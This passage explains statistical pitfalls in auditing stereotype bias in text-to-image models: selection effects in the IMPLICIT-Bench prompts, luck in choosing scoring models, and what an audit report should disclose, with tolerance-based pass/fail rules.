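Choosing prompts can also be a selection step. IMPLICIT-Bench contains only prompts whose images leaned towards a stereotype. The average stereotype score was 1.62 out of 5 for all candidate prompts and 3.39 for those that Dai and colleagues kept.

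Some prompts passed the selection by luck, because three images per prompt are a small sample. To check this, the researchers generated images from new seeds for 300 kept and 300 rejected prompts. The proportion leaning towards the stereotype fell from 86.6 to 61.2 percent among the kept prompts and rose from 0 to 8.7 percent among the rejected ones. Most of the stereotyped prompts were still stereotyped, so the benchmark does measure a real bias, but the original images overstated it.

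This could lead an auditor to credit a filter with an improvement it did not make. Suppose the auditor uses the original images as the "before" set and newly generated, filtered images as the "after" set. The proportion of prompts leaning towards the stereotype would fall by about 25 points even if the filter kept images at random. The auditor can avoid this by choosing prompts with one set of seeds and taking both the raw and the selected images from another.

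If a developer chooses a criterion by trying ten scoring models on one pool and picking the one with the smallest loss, part of that model's advantage is probably luck. The developer should measure that loss again on a new pool before publishing the result.

### What a report should disclose

Rahman and colleagues list the evidence that a model's provider should give an auditor, including prompts, seeds, guidance scales, sampler settings and a record of which model produced the images. A test of selection also needs:

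- the criterion and its version, the cut-off or number of candidates, and the rule for breaking ties
- the number of images from each perceived group before and after selection, for each prompt, including blocked images and those without a clear label
- the results of random selection with the same numbers per prompt
- who or what assigned the labels, with error rates for kept and rejected images
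- the reference distribution and the reason for choosing it
- the intervals, and whether they allow for differences between prompts

The auditor should also set a tolerance in advance, meaning the largest acceptable loss. In Rahman and colleagues' audit, a system passes if the whole interval lies within the tolerance and fails if the whole interval lies beyond it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. In the example of the 4,000 images, the interval for the fall in the group's share ran from 2.3 to 5.1 points. This would be a failure with a tolerance of 2 points, but with a tolerance of 3 it would be inconclusive and the auditor would need a larger pool.
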